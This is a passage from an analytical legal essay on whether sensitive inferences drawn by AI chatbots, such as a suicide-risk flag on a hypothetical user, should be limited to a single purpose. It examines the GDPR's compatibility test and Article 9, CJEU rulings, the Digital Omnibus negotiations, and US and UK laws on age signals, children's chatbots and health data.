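| A trained employee reads the conversation to check the flag | The link is close, since a wrong flag leads to a wrong reply. Karin may not expect a reader, and the messages are sensitive. Hiding her name and restricting access would help. | Probably compatible | Whether the reasoning about Digi's tests extends to sensitive data |
| The system stores the inference in memory and uses it for months | It still helps to answer her, but she may not expect a lasting record, and a mistake could affect unrelated replies. | Doubtful, unless she knows of the entry and can delete it | Whether the relevant context is one conversation or her whole use of the service |
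| The provider reports her to the police as a suicide risk | Both uses aim to protect her. The recipient, the action and the possible harm are very different, and most flags are wrong. | Incompatible on the flag alone; arguable after human review if the danger seems immediate | How much weight a small chance of saving her life should carry |
| A company pays to show her advertisements for a sleep remedy | There is no real link. The advertiser profits from a vulnerability that she did not disclose. | Incompatible | Very little here; more if the system used only the word "sleep" in her question |
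| Engineers train a detector on her messages and label | Better detection may help later users, but Karin gains little, and the label may be wrong. Coding her identity and barring decisions about her reduce the risk. | Open; depends mainly on the safeguards | Whether product development counts as scientific research |
| The provider counts her in a published statistic | Article 5 treats statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. A large total has no direct effect on her. | Compatible if nobody can identify her or use the count against her | How small a group the provider may report on |

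The compatibility rule and the strict rule differ most clearly on the staff check. The compatibility rule lets an employee who is a stranger to Karin read her messages, because the check serves the same reply that the inference was meant to improve. This justification is weaker if the employee may also recommend a ban or a call to the police, because the check is then the first step in a different use.

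To justify the police report, a provider might cite Recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble, which ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* reproduces. The recital treats telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security as a legitimate interest of the controller, unless a binding duty of secrecy forbids it. But it would fit a user who threatened to attack a school much better than it fits Karin, who, if she endangers anyone, endangers herself.

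Good intentions are not enough to make a new use compatible with the original purpose. The supermarket wanted its customers to be healthier, but the Working Party still thought that its plan raised significant problems of compatibility, partly because the supermarket could have put the leaflets in the shop instead. The same reasoning counts against the sleep-coaching offer that Karin's provider might make a year later, because the provider could advertise the service to everyone without looking up which users it believes to be suicidal.

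Lawyers also disagree about whether a use found compatible with the original purpose needs a further legal basis. Recital 50 suggests that it needs none beyond the one that allowed the controller to collect the data. The commentary *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* calls that sentence misleading and argues that every processing operation needs a legal basis, including one that changes the purpose. If the provider collected Karin's messages because it needed them to perform its contract with her, it might struggle to show that the contract also required it to train a detector on them.

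### What purpose limitation leaves to other rules

A provider can stick to one purpose and still break the law. Suppose it uses the inference only to offer Karin a helpline number, but feeds the detector her location history when it works just as well without it. The provider has breached data minimisation, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires.

Digi broke the rule on storage limitation. After correcting the fault, the company forgot to delete its test database and kept it for nearly 18 months, until an ethical hacker showed that he could reach the data of about 322,000 people. The Hungarian regulator fined the company about €248,000. The CJEU held that even if testing was a compatible purpose, Digi could not keep the data for longer than the tests and corrections required, and that it made no difference that the delay was an oversight. A label that once helped to answer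 Karin can become unlawful in the same way by staying on her account.

Karin's consent can authorise a new purpose, but only if she gave it freely and knew what she was agreeing to. In one of the Working Party's examples, a tour operator asks everyone in his holiday pictures for permission before posting the pictures on his website, and uses only those of people who say yes. In another, a photo-sharing site announces that it may use everyone's pictures for any purpose unless they delete them within 30 days. The tour operator's use is compatible, and the site's probably is not, even though its users will all have clicked "I accept". Someone who relies on a chatbot at three in the morning may be no freer to refuse new terms than the users of that site.

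Confidentiality limits who may learn something, whereas purpose limitation also restricts how those who already know it may use it. The provider's software could use the inference about Karin to choose an advertisement for her without revealing it to the advertiser or any employee. The provider would then have used her secret for a new purpose, even though nobody had learned it.

### Whether the principle is workable

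Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible*, argues that the GDPR's treatment of purpose specification, among other concepts, is incompatible with the prospects of "Big Data" analysis. An analyst who searches millions of conversations for unexpected patterns can't say beforehand what the patterns will be useful for, so a company that must name every use in advance may never find the most valuable uses.

Häuselmann (2024), in *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, describes a similar problem in unsupervised machine learning, which looks for patterns without being given the right answers, so the processing itself determines the purpose. Häuselmann concludes that such processing violates purpose limitation, whereas Zarsky faults the law. They agree on much of the problem and disagree mainly about whether the law or the practice should change.

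Finck and Biega (2021) argue in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Personalisation, Profiling and Decision-Making Systems* that purpose limitation and data minimisation still play an important role in reducing the risks of these systems. The published version, *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, shows that systems could technically use much less data than they do, and examines the obstacles to compliance. This is good evidence against the claim that companies need all the data they collect. But it supports data minimisation more directly than purpose limitation, because a system can use very little data for an unrelated purpose.

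Zarsky's objection has less force against a suicide detector than against an open-ended search for patterns. Whoever builds the detector knows what it is meant to detect and can decide in advance what should happen after a detection. If the provider later discovers a valuable new use for the labels, it can apply the test in Article 6(4) or ask users for consent. That may be slow and expensive, and some useful projects will fail the test, but the provider can still comply.

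The objection is stronger for the estimates of distress that form inside a language model as it reads. Nobody decided to infer Karin's state of mind, so nobody specified a purpose, and the estimate may affect a reply about her pension as easily as one about her sleep. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose adapting the principle to trained models, which raise separate problems. Once the provider attaches a probe or saves a reading, it can readily state and enforce a purpose for the estimate. Until then, it can state a purpose for the conversation as a whole, but it may be unable to tell which replies the estimate has influenced.

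## When an inference counts as health or other special-category data

Article 9 of the GDPR may prohibit Karin's provider from using its inference about her even if the use passes the compatibility test. The article prohibits companies from processing certain kinds of personal data, including health data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. If the conclusion that Karin may be suicidal is health data, the provider needs an exception for everything it does with that conclusion, even giving her a gentler reply.

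### The ban and its exceptions

Special-category data means only the types of data listed in Article 9. The list covers data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health "which reveal information about his or her health status". Recital 35, in the preamble, includes past and future health and mentions disease risk. The information can come from a doctor, a device or any other source.

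Companies often rely on a contract with the user or a legitimate interest to process ordinary data, but neither lifts the ban. The table shows the exceptions a chatbot provider is most likely to claim.

| Exception in Article 9(2) | What it requires | Could it cover the inference about Karin? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | An express statement agreeing to one or more specified purposes | Yes, if the provider asked her separately and she was free to refuse |
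| Vital interests | A need to protect someone's life when the person is physically or legally unable to consent | Perhaps in an emergency, but not for routine screening |
| Data the person has manifestly made public | A deliberate choice to publish | No, because she wrote to the chatbot in private |
| Substantial public interest | A proportionate EU or national law with specific safeguards | Only if a legislature has passed such a law |
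| Health care | A need for diagnosis or treatment, under a law or a contract with a health professional, and a duty of secrecy | Possibly in a clinic's app, hardly in a general-purpose chatbot |
| Research and statistics | A proportionate law and safeguards | Possibly for a published total, but not for decisions about Karin |

A general-purpose chatbot will therefore usually need explicit consent. Karin's provider could ask every new user for permission to look for signs of distress in order to respond to them. Some users will refuse or ignore the question, and the provider would have to leave detection off for them, even though some will be in danger. It could switch off a separate detector, but it has no obvious way to switch off the estimate of distress that forms inside the language model as it processes their messages.

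A legislature could solve part of this problem with a law under the public-interest exception. A law that permitted detection only to offer help would put the strict rule into statute.

### Why a compatible use still needs an exception

The ban in Article 9 applies to all processing, which the GDPR defines to include storing, consulting, using and disclosing data. A new use of special-category data must therefore fall under an exception to the ban, even if it passes the compatibility test in Article 6(4). One of that test's five factors is whether the data belong to a special category, but this only makes a new use harder to justify. If compatibility were enough, a company could avoid the ban by collecting health data under one exception and then finding a related use for them.

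In *Case C-474/24* (*NADA Austria*, 2026), a dispute over doping bans, the CJEU told the Austrian judges to check whether publishing the athletes' data was proportionate under Articles 5 and 6. If the data concerned health, the judges also had to check whether an exception in Article 9 applied. The case supports treating these tests separately.

At most, Recital 50 lets a provider put data to a compatible new use without a separate legal basis under Article 6. The provider still needs an Article 9 exception for special-category data. Suppose Karin has agreed to let the system look for signs of distress so it can adjust its replies. Having staff check her flag is probably compatible with that purpose, but her consent does not cover an employee reading her messages, so the check needs new consent or another exception. So does the published statistic, even though Article 5 treats statistics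 as compatible.

European law on health inferences is therefore closer to the strict rule than it would be under the compatibility test alone. The provider may still add purposes, but each must fall within an exception.

### Four judgments on what data reveal

A doctor's diagnosis is plainly health data, but data from which someone could work out a diagnosis is harder to classify. The Court of Justice has dealt with such data in four judgments since 2022.

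In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests. The declaration, which an ethics commission was to publish online, included his partner's name. A reader can infer the declarant's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a protected trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

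Article 9 refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" health. The court rejected a reading in which only "revealing" covers deductions, partly because the definition of health data also uses the word "reveal".

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) arose after the German competition authority prohibited Meta from combining people's Facebook data with their activity on other websites and apps without their consent. The EU Court of Justice held that Meta processes special-category data if a user's visits to such sites reveal a protected trait, even if the information is incorrect or Meta was not trying to obtain it. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban on processing special-category data applies to the whole set.

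The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued him for processing customers' orders without their explicit consent. The court held that the orders were health data even if it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had thought any conclusion about the customers' health too hypothetical because they might be buying for someone else.

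*NADA Austria* involved four athletes with doping bans who wanted two Austrian anti-doping bodies to keep their names off the internet. One publishes a list with each athlete's name, sport, violation and ban. The other issues press releases that also name the prohibited substance. The Austrian court asked, in its second question, whether this information is health data.

According to the CJEU, data concern health if they can reveal information about a person's health "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". But the bare fact that an athlete broke anti-doping rules and received a ban is not in principle health data, because nothing connects it to the athlete's health. Even naming the banned substance is generally not enough to make it health data.

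But together with other information, the name or category of the substance may reveal something about the athlete's health. The court gives the example of an athlete who takes a banned substance to treat a medical condition without having applied for permission to do so. The Austrian court therefore has to look at all the circumstances of the publication.

The answer also covers future health. The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht takes this to include information from which someone could infer that a substance may harm the athlete later (*Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026). It advises organisations to consider what readers could deduce by combining a publication with other available information.

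Karin's question about her pension is like the bare doping ban, since people ask about pensions for many reasons. Combined with the handover note, the cat and her remark about not planning a month ahead, the question may reveal something about her mental health. A suicide flag is also partly a prediction, so the reference to future health makes it harder for the provider to argue that the flag isn't health data because it describes only what might happen.

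In all four cases, the court considered what someone could deduce from the data. Karin's provider has made the deduction itself and recorded the result, so her label is a clearer case than a partner's name or an order for medicine. Her messages are a less clear case. In *Lindenapotheke*, the court accepted a probable link to health, but it has not said how weak the link may be, and only 12% of suicide flags are correct at the middle threshold in the earlier example.

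### The UK test looks at intention

The United Kingdom kept Article 9 in its own version of the GDPR, but these four judgments do not bind its courts because they all came after the UK left the EU. Guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a different test, based mainly on whether an organisation sets out to infer a protected trait or to treat people differently because of it. If so, the inference can be special-category data even if it is a poor guess. If the organisation has no such aim and someone could merely guess at the trait, the data usually remain ordinary personal data.

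Both tests cover the label on Karin's account, because her provider built a detector to find people at risk. The results may differ for her messages before the detector has scanned them. Under the UK test, the messages are ordinary data unless she states something about her health in them or the provider stores them to infer her health. After *Meta*, a European court would consider what the messages can reveal, regardless of the provider's aim.

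The difference between the UK and EU tests also matters when nobody asked for the inference. Suppose an advertising system learns that people who write at three in the morning about handing over their work tend to buy sleep remedies, but never labels anyone as ill. In the UK, the company could say that it meant to sell sleep remedies, not to infer anything about health. That defence would not work in the EU if the combination of data reveals a health condition. The UK test is easier to apply, but it gives companies a reason not to examine what their systems have learned.

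### Which vulnerabilities are covered

A depression score is health data, whether a doctor or an automated detector produces it. If a provider scores all its users, even a record that one of them is almost certainly not depressed is health data, because it is information about that user's mental health.

The label "lonely" on its own probably falls outside Article 9, because loneliness is not an illness. But if the account also records that the user sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends, the same label may suggest depression. An ordinary label can therefore become health data when the system adds others to the account, even if the label itself stays the same.

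An inference that a user is gullible falls outside Article 9 unless it suggests a condition such as dementia. A fraudster might pay more for a list of easily persuaded people than for a list of people with depression, but only the second list clearly contains special-category data. An inference that a user is in debt also falls outside Article 9, but an inference that the debts come from a gambling addiction is about health.

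A guess that a user is a child is not special-category data, because age is not on the Article 9 list. The provider therefore does not need an Article 9 exception to record the guess, which makes it easier to adapt the service for children but also easier to reuse the guess for other purposes. The GDPR protects children in other ways, for example by requiring a parent's authorisation when an online service relies on a young child's consent.

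A prediction that a user may hurt someone is also outside the list of special categories, unless it attributes the danger to a mental illness. Article 10 restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, but that probably doesn't include a forecast of violence.

Under *Meta*, the label "may be suicidal" can count as health data even if it is false and Karin is only moving to Canada. This rule makes sense because a false label can harm her as much as a true one if an insurer or employer believes it. If only true inferences counted, the provider would also have to know whether Karin was suicidal before it could know whether the ban applied to its guess.

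Most of these vulnerabilities therefore fall outside Article 9 on their own. So do age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, the four attributes that the TalkTuner dashboard displayed. The provider needs only an ordinary legal basis for such inferences, and the compatibility test is the main restriction on new uses. Article 9 alone cannot protect users from exploitation, because a system can exploit a person's debt or trustfulness without inferring anything about their health.

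### Whether nearly every conversation is sensitive

Critics of the broad reading object that it leaves almost nothing outside the ban. A user who asks for gluten-free recipes may have coeliac disease, and one who asks when the sun sets during Ramadan is probably Muslim. A long conversation about work or family usually contains several such clues. If the provider stores all its conversations together, the rule on mixed data in *Meta* could make the whole collection special-category data.

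Providers would then need explicit consent for almost everything they do. Users would see the same request whether a provider wanted to correct their spelling or assess their risk of suicide, and most would probably agree without reading it. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that inference makes nearly all personal data potentially sensitive. He wants the law to focus on harm and risk instead of kinds of data. That approach would fit the prohibited-use rule better than Article 9 does.

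In *NADA Austria*, the court required a link between the information and the athlete's health, so a doping ban did not become health data merely because someone might speculate about the athlete's body. By the same reasoning, a single request for a recipe would often not be enough to count as health data. The judgment is less helpful for a chatbot that remembers a user for years, because its provider always has other information to combine with the request.

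The objection is much weaker against inferences than against conversations, because a provider may not know what its stored messages could reveal but knows if it has built a system to detect suicide risk. The Court of Justice could narrow the protection of raw messages and still apply Article 9 to every health label. That would resemble the UK test, although the Court would have to qualify its statement in *Meta* about intention.

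### The Digital Omnibus

A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, leaked in early November 2025, would have limited most of Article 9's ban to data that "directly reveal" a protected trait. Karin's messages don't directly reveal a health condition, so they would probably have become ordinary data. The label might have stayed within Article 9 because it refers to her mental health, but the provider could have argued that a guess does not directly reveal anything.

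The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published later that month. The proposal contained other changes that affect sensitive inferences, including one to Article 5(1)(b) and one to Article 9.

The Commission proposed that research and statistics, which Article 5(1)(b) already treats as compatible purposes, should count as compatible regardless of the factors in Article 6(4). It also proposed a definition of scientific research that could include work with a commercial aim. Karin's provider could then have described training a suicide detector as research and avoided the compatibility test, though it would still have needed an exception under Article 9. An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, removed the new definition, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal.

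The main change to Article 9 was a new exception for developing and operating AI. According to a presidency note from the Council of the EU, the exception should apply only if the controller does not aim to process special-category data but some remains anyway. It could cover a stray remark about an illness in a large training dataset, but it would not cover a detector built to find suicidal users or a set of conversations chosen for their suicide labels.

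KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the version that the member states later adopted. A company that finds special-category data must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. This rule could increase the number of sensitive inferences, because a company that searches millions of conversations for health data needs a classifier that can recognise illness.

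According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, one draft in the negotiations would have excluded data collected through prompts from the AI exception. If the final law includes that limit, Karin's provider could not use the exception to train on what she typed, even if her remarks about health were incidental.

The member states also disagreed about the ordinary legal basis for AI. The Commission had proposed a new Article 88c, which would have let companies rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data for AI, but the June 2026 draft left it out. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained that this omission and the changes to the Article 9 exception left little real simplification for AI.

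By late June, the presidency had produced five compromise texts, and the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) was ready for approval. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council then took the mandate off its agenda because eight member states, led by Germany, had asked for more time.

The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The provision on legitimate interests had returned as Article 88bis. The privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the provision would automatically put the interests of AI companies above users' rights, even for chats from decades ago, but KIberblick says that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned.

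Even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis would not by itself permit the provider to use a suicide label, because legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 9. Article 88bis would matter much more for inferences that Article 9 does not cover, such as that the user is in debt, gullible or a child.

The Council also kept the definition of personal data but added that pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people they describe. If Karin's provider replaced her name with a code and sent her label to an outside laboratory, the laboratory might not have to observe purpose limitation. According to KIberblick, the GDPR would apply again if the laboratory passed the data to someone who could identify her, and it would always apply to a company working on the provider's behalf.

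*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The Council cannot begin final negotiations with the Commission and the European Parliament until the Parliament agrees on its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, and Aura Salla, from the centre-right, are leading the Parliament's work. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Salla wants real deregulation. In October they were still working through more than 1,500 amendments.

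## Laws that already limit what an inference may be used for

Article 9 does not cover a guess that a user is a child, but age is the fact about users that U.S. regulators have come closest to limiting to a single purpose. Other laws ban certain uses of what a company learns about people or require consent for them, and a recent British law makes one kind of reuse easier.

### Age checks

The US children's privacy rule requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to any other service whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13. This makes age checks awkward, because an operator may have to scan a child's face or identity card before finding out that the scan required a parent's consent.

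Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Makes It Easier for Online Services to Use Age Verification Technologies* (2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission issued on 25 February 2026. Under the statement, the FTC will not act against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age, provided they meet certain conditions. They must use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly afterwards, and take reasonable steps to establish that their method is likely to be reasonably accurate.

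The FTC's statement is very close to the strict rule, but it suits a face scan much better than a chatbot. If a chatbot provider guesses a user's age from conversations, it collected them to answer the user, not solely to check age. The statement therefore may not protect the provider, and its conditions may not limit what the provider does with the guess. It is also unclear whether the conditions cover the result of an age check or only the evidence for it. A service must be able to use the result for something, such as switching on protections for children, or the check would be pointless. The statement is only an enforcement policy, which the FTC can withdraw.

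The COPPA Rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, relies mainly on parental consent but limits the use of a few kinds of data to one purpose. A service that collects contact details to protect a child's safety may not use them for anything unrelated to that child's safety. If it relies on the rule's exception for voice recordings, it must delete each recording immediately after responding to the child's request. Under eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, a service may keep children's data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it was collected for. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with the latest amendments, according to Banks's *FTC Encourages Use of Technologies for Age Verification in COPPA Statement*.

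The rule defines personal information partly as information about a child that the service "collects online from the child". A company could argue that it produced a label itself rather than collecting it from the child. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot could also argue that an estimate of a user's age is not actual knowledge, which gives it a reason to avoid making the estimate more certain.

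### California's age signal

From 1 January 2027, California will require operating system providers to ask for the age of a device's main user at account setup. Apps will then receive a signal placing the user in one of four age brackets. The signal works like a label that one company creates and many others use, although it is not an inference because it repeats what the account holder entered.

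A California Assembly analysis describes an early draft of AB 1043 that had something like a strict rule, limiting use of the data to providing the signal. CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025) shows that later drafts still required the age for the "sole purpose" of providing the signal, but that the legislature removed the word "sole" before passing the bill.

The legislature amended the law in September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), app developers must use the signal to comply with applicable law. They may not request more information than they need to comply, or share the signal with third parties for purposes the law does not require. Nobody may request a signal unless a law requires it. But the text does not expressly prohibit a developer that has the signal from using it internally for something else, such as choosing which subscription offer to show a 17-year-old.

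If a developer has "clear and convincing information" that a user's age differs from what the signal indicates, the law requires it to rely on that information instead. For example, a provider may have to treat a user as a child if the signal indicates an adult but the user tells the chatbot every evening about seventh-grade homework and a twelfth birthday party. The limits on requesting and sharing apply only to the signal, so the law can require a provider to act on its own inference without restricting what else the provider does with that inference.

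A child who uses a chatbot only through its website may never send a signal, because the law applies to apps from an app store. Alajaji (2026), in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, welcomed the legislature's decision to drop an expansion that would have affected ordinary web browsing. Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation.

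### A list of permitted uses for children's conversations

California passed a broader restriction on the same day. Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers companion chatbots. California defines these by their ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so the term could include a general-purpose assistant. From 1 July 2027, an operator may use or share personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot only as necessary for purposes on a short list:

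- providing or maintaining a product or service the child requested
- protecting user safety, security or the integrity of the service
- complying with the law or defending legal claims

This is the reverse of the prohibited-use rule, because any use not on the list is forbidden unless another part of the law authorises it. If Karin were 15 and lived in San Diego, her provider could use its inference to answer her gently and probably to have a trained employee check the flag. It could not sell the inference or use it to estimate how much she would pay for a subscription. The list is still much looser than the strict rule, because "protecting user safety" is as broad as the purpose "to keep users safe", and a provider could use it to justify training a better suicide detector on her messages.

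The law uses the state's general privacy act's definition of personal information, and that definition includes some inferences. An operator might argue that it generated an inference rather than gathering it "through" the chatbot. That reading would defeat much of the restriction, because the operator could then do things with its inferences that it may not do with the messages they came from.

The advertising provisions distinguish between what a child asks for and what the chatbot infers. An operator may not use personal information about children from their conversations to target advertising at them. It may show age-appropriate advertisements based on age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods or services that the child expressed in that session, but it may not use these details to build a profile. The operator may therefore show a pillow advertisement to a 15-year-old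 who asks about pillows, but may not choose the advertisement based on an inference that she is depressed.

Memory from earlier conversations must be off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. But the definition of this memory excludes information necessary to ensure the child's safety, so a label about suicide risk could be kept longer than a note about the child's favourite band. Another provision requires operators to keep some conversations about self-harm for at least three years.

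Operators can avoid determining users' ages by giving everyone the children's protections. If Karin is an adult, her data would then get the same limits, and the operator would make one fewer sensitive inference. Perhaps few operators will choose this option, because the default settings would also limit adults to two hours of chatting a day until the operator actually knew they were not children.

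Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Children who suffer actual harm can sue if the operator failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful advertising in the chat, but the law does not let them sue over other breaches of the data limits. A family would also struggle to discover that a company had reused a label internally. Independent audits must examine the operator's controls on data use, but the first are not due until 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

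### Bans on advertising and exploitation

Utah's HB 452 has restricted advertising by mental health chatbots since May 2025. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars the supplier of such a chatbot from using what a user writes to decide which product to advertise or how to present the advertisement. The supplier also may not use the user's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless it is for the chatbot itself. The supplier could therefore advertise its premium version to a user because she sounds desperate, but it could not tailor the advertisement to her desperation.

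The law also bars the supplier from selling users' messages or identifiable health information, or sharing them with third parties, with a few exceptions for health information. One exception lets the supplier share health information with a contractor that helps run the chatbot, if both follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. The law defines health information as any information relating to a person's physical or mental health, so a suicide label would qualify, and the supplier could not sell it to a life insurer. The law does not stop the supplier from training its own models on the label or keeping it for years.

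Utah's law applies only to chatbots that hold conversations similar to those with a therapist, and only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, a regulatory agreement over a mental health chatbot for students helped shape the law, which may explain its narrow scope. A general-purpose provider will say that it sells an assistant for writing emails. Many people turn to such assistants for emotional support, so a court might find it reasonable to expect that help. Utah's regulator would first have to bring the case, and it can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

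Article 26(3) of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries, prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. Unlike the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR, this ban applies even if the user consents. National regulators enforce it, together with the European Commission for the largest platforms.

The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. Instagram does this, but a private conversation with a chatbot is not public. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine under the act, but Article 26 applies only to online platforms. Karin's provider can therefore argue that the EU's clearest ban on advertising to people based on their health does not apply to it, although the GDPR still does.

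The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they publish anything. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, so it can protect a child or someone deep in debt. But the prohibition applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that pushes a suicidal user towards a ruinous loan might meet this test, but an advertisement for an overpriced pillow almost certainly would not, even if the system chose it because the user seemed suicidal.

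Another part of Article 5 forbids the inference itself by barring employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret these exceptions narrowly and do not allow an employer to use such a system to detect burnout or depression. However, they apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. If Karin wrote from a work account, the ban would stop her employer from analysing her typing rhythm for signs of despair, but not from analysing her words.

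### Consent in Washington, Connecticut and California

Some American states regulate health inferences about adults through consent. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, covers data that identify a person's past, present or future health, including data a company infers from non-health information by machine learning. The Act also treats inferring data as collecting it, which avoids the difficulty in European law of deciding when an inference acquires its purpose. A company needs consent for a specified purpose before it draws a health inference, unless the inference is necessary to provide something the person requested.

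If Karin lived in Seattle, her provider could argue that it can't answer a question about sleeplessness responsibly without considering why she is awake. It could hardly make that argument for using the inference in advertising, which would need her consent. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent under the act. To sell the inference, the provider would need a separate signed authorisation that expires after a year.

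Washington's Attorney General can enforce the act, and so can individuals, which is unusual among American privacy laws. But individuals must sue under the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their business or property. Someone whose insurance premium went up could probably sue, but someone who was only humiliated might not be able to.

Connecticut's privacy law treats personal data as consumer health data if a company uses them to identify a person's physical or mental health condition or diagnosis. Karin's question about her pension would become health data once a detector used it to look for depression. The company needs consent to process such data. Since July 2026, people have had a right to see the inferences a company has made about them. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so a user who discovers a false label can't sue under it.

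The definition of personal information in California's general privacy act includes inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, such as "psychological trends". In 2022, the state's Attorney General concluded that people who request their data are entitled to see inferences the company generated internally. An inference that an AI uses only to reply more gently, without creating a profile, may fall outside this part of the definition.

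The act is closer to the compatibility rule than to a consent requirement. A company may use personal information for the original purpose of collection, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Users can also tell the company to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information, to what an average person would expect from the service, but the company may use it more broadly until they do.

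### Reuse for safeguarding in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the compatibility rule for some purposes. Since February 2026, UK law has treated a new use of personal data as compatible with the original purpose if the new use is necessary to safeguard a vulnerable person, so the controller no longer has to weigh factors such as the link between the two purposes. If the controller originally relied on consent, this applies only when it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent again.

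Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable. An adult counts only if the controller has reasonable cause to suspect that the person needs care and support, is at risk of neglect or harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. Karin has a job and lives independently, so she might not qualify even if she is suicidal. It is also doubtful whether a flag that is usually wrong gives reasonable cause for suspicion, though the conversation itself might.

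A provider still needs a separate condition for using health data under the act. British law already has one for safeguarding, but it generally requires a reason for acting without the person's consent. The new provision therefore makes the biggest difference to inferences that are not about health, such as that a user is a child. A provider may be able to reuse data from its advertising system to protect a child, but the act does not make advertising a compatible use of a safeguarding label.

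### How the laws compare with the three rules

| Law | Closest rule | Position in December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC statement on age checks | Strict | In effect | FTC |
| US children's privacy rule | Parental consent, with strict limits on a few kinds of data | In force | FTC and state attorneys general |
| California's age-signal law | Strict on sharing, unclear on internal use | Begins January 2027 | California Attorney General |
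| Adam's Law, California | List of permitted uses | Data limits begin July 2027 | Public prosecutors; children for some violations |
| Utah HB 452 | Prohibited-use | In force | Utah Division of Consumer Protection |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Prohibited-use | In force | National regulators and the European Commission |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Prohibited-use | In force | Mainly national regulators |
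| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Consent | In force | Washington Attorney General and individuals |
| Connecticut's privacy law | Consent | In force | Connecticut Attorney General |
| California's general privacy act | Compatibility, with a right to object | In force | California's privacy agency and Attorney General |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Compatibility, loosened for safeguarding | In force | UK data protection regulator |

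None of these laws applies the strict rule to an inference about an adult's mental state. Legislators and regulators have come closest to the strict rule with age checks, where the information has one obvious use and a company can delete the evidence once it has an answer. An inference that someone may be suicidal has several plausible uses, and some of them, such as checking whether the inference is right, require keeping the evidence for a while. A strict rule for such inferences would be new law, and its supporters would have to show why consent or a ban on the worst uses is not enough.

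## The argument for a single purpose, premise by premise

Someone who wants a law of this kind could argue as follows:

1. Drawing a sensitive inference can wrong people or expose them to harm, even if they freely gave every piece of information behind it.
2. Users tell a chatbot things for a reason, and that reason sets the terms on which the company may use what it learns.
3. Using the inference for anything else harms users or makes them stop confiding.
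4. Consent, rights to accuracy and bans on particular harms do not protect users well enough.

Therefore, a sensitive inference should serve only the purpose for which the system drew it.

Philosophers and legal scholars have written about all four premises, though mostly in support of other conclusions.

### Whether drawing an inference can wrong someone

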